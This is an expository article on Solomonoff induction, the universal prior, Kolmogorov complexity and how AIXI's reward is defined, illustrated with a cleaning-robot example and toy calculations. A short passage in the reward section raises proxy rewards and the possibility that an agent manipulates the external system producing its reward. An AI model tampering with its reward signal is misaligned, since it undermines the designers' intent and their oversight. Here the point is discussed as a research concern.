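# Solomonoff induction and how AIXI's reward is defined in every possible situation

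## Agents, observations and the problem of defining reward

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting a sequence of observations. It takes every computer program that could have printed the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and forecasts from what those programs print next. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses this method to choose actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the programs.

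No real computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, so they serve as limiting cases. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI this way. If an agent's score is its expected total reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

In this scheme, the reward is a number that arrives with each observation. AIXI has no list of good and bad states of the world and never has to recognise them. Whatever happens, the latest input contains a number, so the agent still has something to maximise. It is harder to say how useful this guarantee is.

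Ray Solomonoff was already interested in induction when he studied physics in Chicago in the late 1940s, and he exchanged views there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, according to Gács and Vitányi's *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011). Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) gave sequences prior probabilities according to the length of the inputs that make a general-purpose computer print them. The paper offered four versions of the idea but few rigorous results, and his proof that the predictions converge on the truth appeared only in 1978. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 independently proposed the underlying measure of complexity, now called Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* describes this measure as a side product of Solomonoff's work on induction. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal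 Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts, called AIξ, and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005.

### The interaction loop

Consider a cleaning robot in a flat. Once a minute it does one of four things: drive forward, turn, vacuum, or return to its dock. It then gets a sensor reading of "clear", "dust" or "bump". With the reading, it receives a 1 if its owner pressed a button on their phone during that minute and a 0 otherwise.

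The formal model only adds names to this example. The robot's action in minute t is aₜ, the sensor reading is the observation oₜ, and the number from the button is the reward rₜ. The observation and reward together form the percept eₜ. The sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, such as "vacuum if the last reading was dust, otherwise drive forward". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. For example, after a dust reading and the action "vacuum", an environment might give probability 0.7 to "clear, reward 1", 0.2 to "clear, reward 0" and 0.1 to "dust, reward 0".

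The environment is everything outside the agent, including the owner's moods, the phone and the cat as well as the floor. Its behaviour may depend on the entire history. Most work on reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents of this kind, assumes that the current state of the world contains all that matters for what comes next (the Markov assumption). AIXI's setting does not, so it allows for an owner who loses interest after a hundred presses, or who holds a grudge about a vase the robot broke in the first week. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, points out that with a little imagination almost any task can be put into this form, from playing chess to landing an aeroplane to writing a prize-winning novel, because the model doesn't specify how the agent or the environment works internally.

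In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and environment as two computers connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The basic theory assumes this protection throughout, but a real robot lacks it because its processor is part of the environment it acts on.

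The reward breaks the symmetry of the picture so far. Hutter places it in the agent's input because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". His 2000 paper, which calls the reward "credit", starts from the related difficulty that, except in special cases, a designer knows neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. A designer who cannot specify the goal beforehand can still convey it to the agent gradually, through rewards.

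In much of reinforcement learning, a "reward function" is a fixed mapping from states of the world to numbers. For AIXI, that mapping is part of the unknown environment, so the agent has to infer it from experience along with everything else. AIXI's reward is always defined in the sense that the agent always receives a number, though it may have no idea why it received that number.

"As much reward as possible" must also be defined more precisely before anyone can maximise it. Legg compares two agents. One collects 0.5 in every cycle; the other averages 0.1 for ninety cycles while it explores, then collects 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads by 50 to 19, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 919 to 500. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count, so the theory attaches a weight, or discount, to each cycle. If each cycle counts for a fixed fraction of the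 one before, the explorer has the higher weighted total once that fraction exceeds about 0.991. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of the weighted rewards. Legg keeps each reward between 0 and 1 and requires the weights to have a finite total, so the sum is finite for every endless history.

### Strings, programs and Kolmogorov complexity

AIXI needs some way to say which environments are simple, and this comes from the theory of computation.

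A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a string is a finite row of symbols, usually bits. Anything with finitely many possible values can be written in bits. Each of the robot's six possible percepts (three readings times two rewards) takes three bits and each of its four actions takes two, so ten minutes of history make a string of fifty bits. Legg restricts rewards to rational numbers so that each percept carries only a finite amount of information.

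A program is a string that a computer can follow as instructions. The standard idealised computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a program for any other Turing machine and reproduce its behaviour. An ordinary laptop would be universal if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The theory picks one universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, and measures the length of every program on it.

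The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses a string of 10,000 ones as its first example. A short loop prints this string, and the program has to specify little besides the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first 10,000 digits of π also have low complexity, even though they look patternless, because a short program can calculate them.

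Most strings have no such shortcut, and we can prove this by counting. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so they can print fewer than 2ᵐ different strings. Therefore, fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n bits has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand, so a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself.

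K depends on the choice of reference machine, but only within limits. If a string has a short program in Java, a LISP machine can print the string by first reading a Java compiler written in LISP and then the Java program. The LISP complexity therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. That length is the same for every string, so it hardly matters for long strings but can outweigh everything else for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore warn that a statement giving the exact complexity of one particular string means little. AIXI also depends on the choice of machine, with larger consequences, because the choice affects what the agent does.

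The other difficulty with K is that no program can compute it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes it as approximable from above. One can run all programs side by side and note the shortest that has printed x and halted so far. This estimate can only go down, and it eventually reaches the right value. But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and might yet print x and halt.

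An environment also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads actions and produces the environment's percepts (or their probabilities). An environment in which the owner presses the button after every fifth vacuuming is simple. One in which the presses follow an arbitrary list of 10,000 entries is complex, because its program has to contain the list. Solomonoff's universal prior converts program length into degree of belief, halving the weight for each extra bit, and AIXI uses a version of this prior for environments.

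### Defined, predictable and intended reward

Now suppose the manufacturer dislikes the button and instead programs the robot to keep the number of dusty floor tiles on its internal map as low as possible. This works well in the showroom. Then the owner lays a carpet over the tiles, or an update replaces the tile map with a three-dimensional model made of surfaces and particles. The goal still refers to tiles, but the robot's model no longer contains any. Formally, the manufacturer defined a function on one set of states, and the robot now has to evaluate a state outside that set. The function has no value there, so the robot cannot use it to rank its actions.

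de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave this predicament its name. He also noted a way round it, which is to define the goal entirely in terms of percepts, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model of the world changes. AIXI does exactly this. Its reward is a function of the percept, and a very dull one: it reads off the part of the percept that holds the number.

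The robot with the button has four actions and six percepts, which make 24 possible combinations a minute and about 63 trillion possible histories of ten minutes. Nobody has thought about more than a handful of these histories, but the input format ensures that every minute of each one has a reward, without anyone having to foresee what happens. If the phone battery dies, for example, the result is a run of zeros, which still count as rewards.

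Three properties of a reward are easy to run together here, and much confusion about AIXI comes from treating one as evidence for another.

A reward is *defined* if every possible history comes with one. This requires that a percept arrives in each cycle and that its reward field holds a legal number. The second condition is a matter of engineering, but the first can fail within the theory because some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture produce percepts for a while and then stop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that there is more than one reasonable way to assign a value when that happens.

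A reward is *predictable* if the agent's probabilities for future rewards approach the true ones as it gains experience. If an owner tosses a coin each minute and presses the button on heads, the rewards are predictable because the agent can learn that the probability is one half. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem does not cover an owner whose presses follow a rule that no program can compute, even as probabilities, but that owner's rewards are just as well defined. Predictability also takes time, whereas the reward in the robot's first minute is defined before the robot has had any chance to learn.

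A reward is *intended* if it measures what the designers wanted. Suppose the cat goes to sleep on the phone and holds the button down. The robot then receives a 1 every minute. This reward is defined and soon very easy to predict, but it doesn't depend on the state of the floor. The tile-counting rule, by contrast, closely tracked what the manufacturer wanted for as long as there were tiles, but was undefined after that.

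Some researchers think that, in principle, little is lost by expressing goals as rewards. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter are more cautious, and prefer to let the agent maximise any of a broad class of utility functions over whole histories, with the reward sum as a special case. The theorems that give conditions under which a discounted sum of rewards can represent a set of preferences typically rely on the Markov assumption, which AIXI's setting drops. Even if Sutton is right that a suitable reward signal exists for every goal, the button on the owner's phone may not supply it.

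De Blanc found the percept-based solution unsatisfactory. He argued that people who build agents care about changes in the world, and that any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. He preferred to define the goal in terms of the world and look for a systematic way to translate it whenever the agent's model changes. This keeps the goal closer to what the designers intended, but does not guarantee that it will always have a value.

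## How Solomonoff's universal prior is built

In a 1960 report quoted in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff gave probability 2^(−n) to a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, so if each has weight 2^(−n), the strings of each length add 1 to the total, and the total is infinite. Solomonoff made an ad hoc fix by adding a factor that shrank the weights of long strings. The formula also produced only powers of two, so it could never yield a predicted probability of two-thirds.

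Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the clean version in 1970, using a different kind of machine to read the descriptions.

### A machine fed with coin tosses

Levin's machine, now known as a monotone Turing machine, has three tapes. It reads bits from an input tape and writes symbols on an output tape, moving in only one direction on each, and does its calculations on a work tape. It cannot erase what it has printed, so more input can only make the output longer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) specifies that the machine waits if it needs another input bit and none is there. A program for this machine doesn't have to halt, unlike the programs that define K(x). It counts as a program for x if it makes the machine's output begin with x. The output symbols can come from any finite alphabet, so each of the cleaning robot's six percepts could be one symbol.

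Now toss a fair coin for each input bit. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

To calculate it, we add up the programs for x, taking care not to count the same coin tosses twice. If the input 0 already makes the machine print x, then so do 00 and 01, which are just longer records of the same run. We therefore count only minimal programs, meaning those that no longer print x if we remove their last bit. A minimal program p with |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and two different ones can never come up in the same run. This gives

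M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all minimal programs p for x.

Solomonoff used this form himself in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008). The total is no longer infinite, because M(x) is now the probability of an event and cannot exceed 1. M(x) also no longer has to be a power of two, because every program for x contributes, not just the shortest. The shortest program still matters most. According to Gács and Vitányi, −log₂ M(x) is at most the length of the shortest program for x, and is smaller than that length by no more than about twice its logarithm.

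### Predicting with a toy machine

Here is a machine that has only four programs:

| Input begins with | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 010101… | 1/4 |
| 110 | 0, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 111 | 111111… | 1/8 |

Three of these programs print output that begins with 0, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Only the last program's output begins with 1, so M(1) = 1/8.

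Prediction with M is ordinary conditioning. Once x has appeared, the probability that the next symbol is a equals M(xa)/M(x), the fraction of M(x) contributed by programs that print a next. Suppose the first symbol was 0. Since M(0) = 7/8, M(00) = 1/2 and M(01) = 1/4, the next symbol is 0 with probability (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7 and 1 with probability (1/4)/(7/8) = 2/7.

These add up to 6/7. The remaining 1/7 belongs to the program 110, which prints nothing after its single 0.

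In an ordinary probability distribution, called a measure, the probability of a string equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol continuations. M is a semimeasure, which means the continuations may add up to less. The difference is the semimeasure loss, L(x) = M(x) − Σ M(xa), summing over all symbols a. In the toy machine, L(0) = 7/8 − 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/8, and dividing by M(0) gives the missing 1/7.

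The loss at x is the probability that the machine prints exactly x and then prints nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the finite sequence x has probability L(x). The toy machine gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to its three infinite outputs and 1/8 to the finite sequence "0", for a total of 1. When the sequence consists of an agent's percepts, some researchers interpret the probability that it ends as the agent's chance of dying.

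### The universal machine and the mixture

The toy machine has only four hypotheses, and M(10) = 0, so if a 1 arrives followed by a 0, forecasting the next symbol requires dividing by zero. The reference machine must be universal to avoid such failures.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, explain what universality means here. They list all monotone machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and give each one a binary code word. No code word is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where one ends. The reference machine reads a code word and then treats the rest of its input exactly as the corresponding machine would. If the code word for T₇ is 1101, the input 1101 followed by p produces whatever T₇ prints when it reads p.

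When the input is random, the first few tosses select a machine and the later ones serve as its input. Write λᵢ(x) for the probability that Tᵢ, fed with coin tosses, prints output beginning with x, and cᵢ for the length of its code word. Then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−cᵢ) λᵢ(x), summed over all machines Tᵢ.

This second definition describes M as a mixture, in which each λᵢ is a hypothesis about where the data come from and 2^(−cᵢ) is its prior weight. As data come in, weight shifts toward the hypotheses that gave those data a high probability.

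Levin also showed that the hypotheses in this mixture are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can produce, for each of its values, a series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value. M itself has this property, because we can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to the estimate of M(x) whenever we find a new minimal program p for x. For the toy machine, the estimate of M(0) might go from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and then stay there. With a universal machine, however, we have no general way to tell how much further an estimate will rise, just as we can't generally tell when an estimate of K(x) is final.

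The class contains every deterministic sequence that a program can print, every coin whose bias a program can calculate, and every other computable probability distribution over sequences. It also contains hypotheses whose probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one.

Textbooks had long treated the coin-toss and mixture definitions as interchangeable because they agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of priors. The formula above shows that every universal machine yields a mixture. To prove the converse, they start from any mixture that gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable semimeasure, with weights that are lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1. They cut each weight into pieces of size 2^(−k) and give each piece a code word of k bits, which yields a universal machine whose M equals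 the mixture. The only exception is the empty string. Every output begins with the empty string, so M gives it probability 1, whereas a mixture gives it less because some of its components do.

The theorem concerns the two families as a whole. If one person picks a machine and another picks a set of weights, they will usually get different priors. The theorem guarantees only that each could have got the other's prior by choosing a different machine or different weights, respectively.

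*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) shows that the fair coin can be replaced with any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For example, a coin that lands heads two times in three generates the same family of priors when combined with all the universal machines suited to it. It is therefore risky to read too much into the rule that each extra bit halves a program's weight, since the same prior can also come from a different coin and a different machine.

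### Why silent programs stay in the mixture

The leak in the toy machine looks easy to fix, since we can see that program 110 stops producing output and could delete it. For a universal machine, though, Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can tell which programs compute proper probability distributions and which leak.

A diagonal argument like the one in Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis shows why. If such an algorithm existed, we could apply it to the list of all machines and keep only those that pass, which would give us a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all computable probability distributions over binary sequences. We could then build a new sequence one symbol at a time, choosing the i-th symbol so that μᵢ gives the sequence up to and including that symbol a probability below 0.6. At least one of 0 and 1 always qualifies, because the probabilities of the two resulting sequences add up to at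 most 1, and we can find it by calculating both with enough precision.

This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. The distribution that gives this one sequence probability 1 is then computable too, so it must be on the list as μⱼ for some j. But we chose the j-th symbol so that μⱼ gives the first j symbols a probability below 0.6. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

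The argument fails for lower semicomputable semimeasures, which is the main reason for using them. A probability currently estimated at 0.5 might still turn out to be above 0.6, so the construction may never finish checking whether it is. An algorithm can list all the members of this larger class and so approximate a mixture of them from below. The drawback is that the mixture also includes the leaky members.

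Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, questions this trade-off and regards the semimeasure as primarily a formal device for obtaining a class that contains universal elements. A mixture of only the computable probability distributions loses no probability and also converges to the right forecasts for every computable source. No algorithm can compute this mixture, but none can compute the forecasts M(xa)/M(x) either. Sterkenburg therefore asks why anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor should not choose the simpler one. M does have the advantage that an algorithm can approximate its values, though not its forecasts, steadily from below.

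For a universal machine, the loss is never zero. Wood and colleagues show this by taking any program whose output begins with x, a string of n symbols, and adding an instruction in front that stops the program once it has printed n symbols. The new program prints x and nothing else. The instruction adds a fixed number of bits plus K(n), the complexity of the number n. So the fraction of M(x) that is lost is at least c·2^(−K(n)), where the constant c > 0 is the same for all strings. For example, a million sensor readings are always compatible with the hypothesis that no further reading will come, and this hypothesis needs only about as many extra bits as it takes to specify the number one million.

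### Solomonoff's normalisation

Solomonoff welcomed Levin's formalism but disliked the missing probability. He removed it by rescaling the forecasts at every step so that they add up to 1. Formally, the normalised prior gives the empty string probability 1 and then follows the rule

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ M(xb), where the sum runs over all symbols b.

After the toy machine has printed 0, normalisation divides 4/7 and 2/7 by their sum, 6/7, giving 2/3 and 1/3. The odds stay at two to one in favour of another 0, but the probabilities of whole strings can rise. The string 00 goes from 1/2 to 7/8 × 2/3 = 7/12, and 01 goes from 1/4 to 7/24. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the rule never lowers the probability of any string. Solomonoff chose it over other normalisations because it makes the ratio of M_norm(x) to M(x) as large as possible for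 all x, which gives the best guarantee on the prediction error.

*On the Computability of AIXI* also describes a different repair, due to Péter Gács, known as the measure mixture. 

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines the measure mixture by removing the contribution of every program that fails to print an infinite sequence, including what the program contributed before it stopped. In the toy machine, this leaves weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. After rescaling, the first symbol is 0 with probability 6/7, whereas Solomonoff's rule gives 7/8 because it counts program 110 until it stops printing. Once the 0 has appeared, both methods give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for the next symbol. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that there doesn't seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the lost probability.

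Normalisation also has the drawback that M_norm is no longer lower semicomputable. Its formula divides by a sum whose estimates keep growing, so an estimate of the result can go down as well as up. Solomonoff argued about this for years with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. In about 1992, Solovay proved that every way of turning M into a measure changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff replied in a 2008 paper that if the data come from a computable source, the expected size of these changes quickly goes to zero under his own rule. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* calls the normalised theory less elegant, but finds no strong argument for insisting on lower semicomputability when the purpose is prediction.

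For some sequences, normalisation matters even in the long run. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) discuss sequences in which every bit appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11. The second bit of each pair is easy to predict, but the choice of pairs need not follow any computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that the normalised probability of the correct second bit converges to 1. They also found sequences of this kind for which the unnormalised probabilities of 0 and 1 infinitely often add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think this failure occurs for some versions of M but not for all.

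### Positive probability and dominance

The toy machine had no forecast after the string 10 because M(10) was zero. A universal machine never has this problem, and the proof is short. One of the machines on the list does nothing except copy its input to its output. Suppose its code word has c bits. If the reference machine reads this code word followed by a string x of n bits, it prints x. Therefore

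M(x) ≥ 2^(−(c+n)) > 0 for every finite string x.

Ten minutes of the robot's percepts take up thirty bits. If c is 20, M gives every possible record of this length a probability of at least 2^(−50), including records in which the robot bumps into something every minute while its owner keeps pressing the button. The denominator in M(xa)/M(x) is therefore never zero, and M provides a forecast after any finite sequence of percepts. A predictor without this property could "go into a coma", a phrase Sterkenburg takes from Kelly, after a single percept to which it had given probability zero.

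Positive probabilities are not enough for learning, though. The copying machine on its own, fed coin tosses, gives every string of n bits the positive probability 2^(−n), but the probability that the next bit is 1 is always one half, even after a million zeros.

M learns because it has a stronger property called dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ there is a constant c_μ > 0 such that

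M(x) ≥ c_μ · μ(x) for every finite string x.

The same holds for every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ. Each such μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture M, and all the other terms in the sum are at least zero, so M(x) is at least the weight of μ times μ(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the constant in this bound as 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program has 100 bits, then M(x) is at least 2^(−100) times μ(x), however long x is.

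Young uses the copying machine to show that dominance is the stronger condition. A machine that prints zeros whatever its input gives a string of n zeros probability 1, while the copying machine gives it 2^(−n). The ratio of the copying machine's probability to the other machine's shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive constant is a lower bound on it for all n.

Dominance doesn't require M's exact construction either. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure and alter it so that the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly one half each. The result is still dominant, but it loses no probability at the first step, so it can't be a universal mixture. They note that dominance is enough to prove that the forecasts converge.

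Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply M to the old question of how confident we should be that the sun will always rise, given that it has risen every day so far. Each 0 stands for a sunrise. As the zeros accumulate, M(00…0) never increases. The distribution that predicts zeros forever is computable, so by dominance M(00…0) cannot fall below a fixed positive number. It therefore converges to a positive limit, and the ratio of each value to the one before tends to 1. This ratio is the probability that M gives to another sunrise tomorrow. By the same reasoning, the probability that the sun will rise on every future day also tends to 1 as past sunrises accumulate.

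## How well the universal prior predicts, and what it assumes

In the sunrise example, dominance alone made the probability of another sunrise converge to 1. The same inequality, M(x) ≥ c_μ · μ(x), limits M's total prediction error when the data come from any computable source μ. This limit grows with the length of μ's program but not with the length of the sequence.

### Counting errors on a computable sequence

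Suppose the robot's owner presses the button according to a fixed rule, and a 100-bit program on the reference machine prints the resulting sequence of ones and zeros. Each minute we guess the symbol with the higher probability under M.

The 100-bit program contributes 2^(−100) to the probability of every initial stretch x of the sequence, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−100). Whenever we guess wrong, the symbol that appeared had a probability of at most one half, since otherwise we would have guessed it. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves M(x). Since M(x) starts at 1, it can halve at most 100 times, so we make at most 100 errors in the endless sequence.

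In the toy machine with four programs, 010101… has a two-bit program, which allows up to two errors. We make only one. We guess the first 0 correctly, then wrongly guess 0 again. M(x) then falls from 7/8 to 1/4, and only the right program is left.

A similar argument limits how far the forecasts fall short of certainty. If the symbol that appeared had probability p, the shortfall was 1 − p, which is never more than ln(1/p). The p's multiply to M(x), so the logarithms add up to ln(1/M(x)), which is at most 100 ln 2. The total shortfall over all time is therefore at most about 69. Bauwens and Kuznetsov state the general bound for a k-bit program as k ln 2 plus a constant.

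### When the source is random

If the owner tosses a coin before each press, nobody can guess right every time, and the best a predictor can do is match the true probabilities. Write x for the symbols before step t, and M(a|x) for the forecast M(xa)/M(x). Solomonoff's 1978 theorem covers any computable distribution μ:

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a|x) − μ(a|x))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols, E is the average over the sequences that μ produces, and the constant depends only on the reference machine.

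The proof starts from dominance, which means that for every string y of n symbols, M(y) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(y), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms shows that ln(μ(y)/M(y)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The average of this logarithm over strings y drawn from μ is the relative entropy of μ with respect to M. Since the bound holds for every y, it also holds for the average.

Both μ(y) and M(y) are products of n one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of n one-step logarithms. The relative entropy over n symbols is therefore the sum of the expected relative entropies of the n one-step forecasts.

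Finally, the squared error of a forecast is at most its relative entropy. If the true probability of a press is 0.7 and M gives 0.5, the squared error over the two symbols is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The relative entropy is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Adding up all the steps and letting n grow gives the theorem.

For a source with K(μ) = 100, the total is at most about 69, ignoring the constant. A forecast for a press that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to that total, so we should expect at most about 3,500 forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that the method predicts well once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

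Even if the average error is small, a few runs could have very large errors. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that such runs are very rare, using a closely related error that compares the square roots of the probabilities. If M's weight for μ is w, the expected total of this error is at most ln(1/w), and the chance that the total exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 20, that is about one in 22,000.

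The number of wrong guesses is also bounded when the source is noisy. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares M with an informed predictor that knows μ. The square roots of their expected numbers of errors differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 11.8 for a 100-bit source. If the informed predictor is expected to make 10,000 errors, guessing with M leads to at most about 12,500 expected errors, or 25% more. If the informed predictor is expected to make a million, the limit for M is about 1,024,000, or 2.4% more.

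Since the expected total is finite, the differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities tend to zero with probability one. But the ratio of forecast to true probability need not approach one for symbols that don't appear. Hutter and Muchnik give a source in which the probability of a 1 after n zeros is 1/(2n³). M's probability for that 1 shrinks more slowly, so M overestimates the true probability by a factor that grows without limit, even though both probabilities go to zero.

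### A total without a timetable

We can't tell from any of this when the errors will stop. A short program can print a trillion zeros and then switch to ones. By then M will be predicting zeros with great confidence, so it will get the switch wrong. The switch can come much later, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. The latest possible switch time grows faster than any computable function of the maximum program length.

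For a computable sequence, Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound for each individual step. The shortfall at step n is at least about 2^(−K(n)) and at most C · 2^(−K(n)), where C depends on the sequence but not on n. The shortfall therefore doesn't shrink steadily. After 1,000,000 ones in a row, M gives a zero more probability than after 982,093 ones, because a million is a simpler number and more short programs switch from ones to a zero there. Both probabilities are tiny, and the total shortfall over all n is still finite.

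Past data can also tighten the bound on future errors. After n symbols, the expected future error is at most (K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for μ given the past data x. Suppose the source repeats one complicated image whose shortest description takes a million bits. The original bound allows errors on the order of a million. After one complete copy, a short program can describe the rest by copying what came before, so the bound drops to a small fraction of that. If the future is nothing like the past, K(μ|x) stays large and the past data help little.

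### A different machine, or an approximation

All these limits depend on the reference machine. The invariance theorem, illustrated earlier with Java and LISP, caps the effect at the length of a compiler. If a rule has a 100-bit program on machine B, and machine A needs a 1,000-bit compiler to run B's programs, predicting with A's prior causes at most 1,100 errors. The extra 1,000 errors hardly matter over a million minutes, but they make the guarantee nearly useless for the robot's first day, which has only 1,440 minutes.

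We can make the compiler as long as we like by choosing a perverse machine. Leike says that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine, but that every guarantee for a finite time depends on the machine. AIXI lacks even the long-run guarantee. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance because such a machine would need to have the string built in. They propose requiring a "natural" machine, meaning one with a short compiler on some agreed standard machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on the standard, and that looking for the most natural one is circular.

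Defenders can also answer that any two versions of M come to agree as data accumulate, with probability one if the source is computable. They answer the separate complaint that M is incomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that these two answers undermine each other, because computable approximations to different versions of M do not always converge to the same forecasts. Someone who uses an approximation therefore can't rely on more data to remove the effect of the choice of machine.

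In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much error a small average inaccuracy can allow on a particular source. They were interested in neural networks, which learn to predict sequences but never do so perfectly. If a predictor's log loss, averaged over the universal mixture, is only η bits worse than the mixture's own, its total squared error on a particular source μ can still be of order η · 2^K(μ).

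Their construction puts the inaccuracy after strings that the mixture considers improbable. Suppose a source has a 30-bit program and always begins with a string to which the mixture gives probability 2^(−30). After this string, we replace the next million forecasts with coin tosses. Averaged over the mixture, this adds less than 0.001 bits of loss. But the source prints a fixed sequence, so under it each of the million forecasts has a squared error of one half, for a total of 500,000. The exact mixture's total would be at most about 21, plus a constant. If we average over all sources according to their prior weights, the extra error is only of order η, so an approximate predictor can do very well on average and still fail badly on a few complicated sources.

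### Random sequences on which M fails

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions. A fair coin could land heads forever, and M's probability for heads would then approach one, although the true probability is one half. One might hope that all the exceptions are as atypical as this one, and that M's forecasts converge on every sequence that looks as if μ had produced it.

Under the usual definition, Martin-Löf's, a sequence looks random if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. By Levin's equivalent definition, a sequence is random for μ if M(x) never exceeds a fixed multiple of μ(x) for every initial segment x of the sequence. Dominance already keeps M(x) above a fixed multiple of μ(x), so on a random sequence the two probabilities stay within constant factors of each other. Two publications gave incorrect proofs that the forecasts also converge on every such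 sequence.

Hutter and Muchnik show that the predictions of some versions of M do not converge to the true probabilities on every random sequence. In their counterexample, the true distribution μ is fair coin tosses, and the sequence is roughly the first random one in alphabetical order. They construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν that predicts poorly on this sequence. For any universal M, either M or an equal mixture of M and ν makes predictions that are wrong by a fixed margin in a non-vanishing fraction of the steps. The mixture is also universal, so at least one universal prior fails. For that prior, the ratio of M(x) to μ(x) stays bounded along the sequence but does not converge.

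Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether every version of M has such a sequence. Leike credits later work by Lattimore and Hutter, from 2013 and 2015, with the general negative result. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) suggests a predictor that avoids this flaw. It finds the computable distribution that best explains the data so far and forecasts with that one alone, which keeps the total squared error finite along every Martin-Löf random sequence. The flaw is mainly of theoretical interest, since the probability that μ produces a bad sequence is zero.

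### Sources that no program describes

M can fail completely on sources outside the class of computable distributions. If each symbol in a sequence is the opposite of M's prediction, M(x) at least halves at every step. By the counting argument above, no program can print such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't apply. Sterkenburg uses the same construction, which goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Carnap, to show that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

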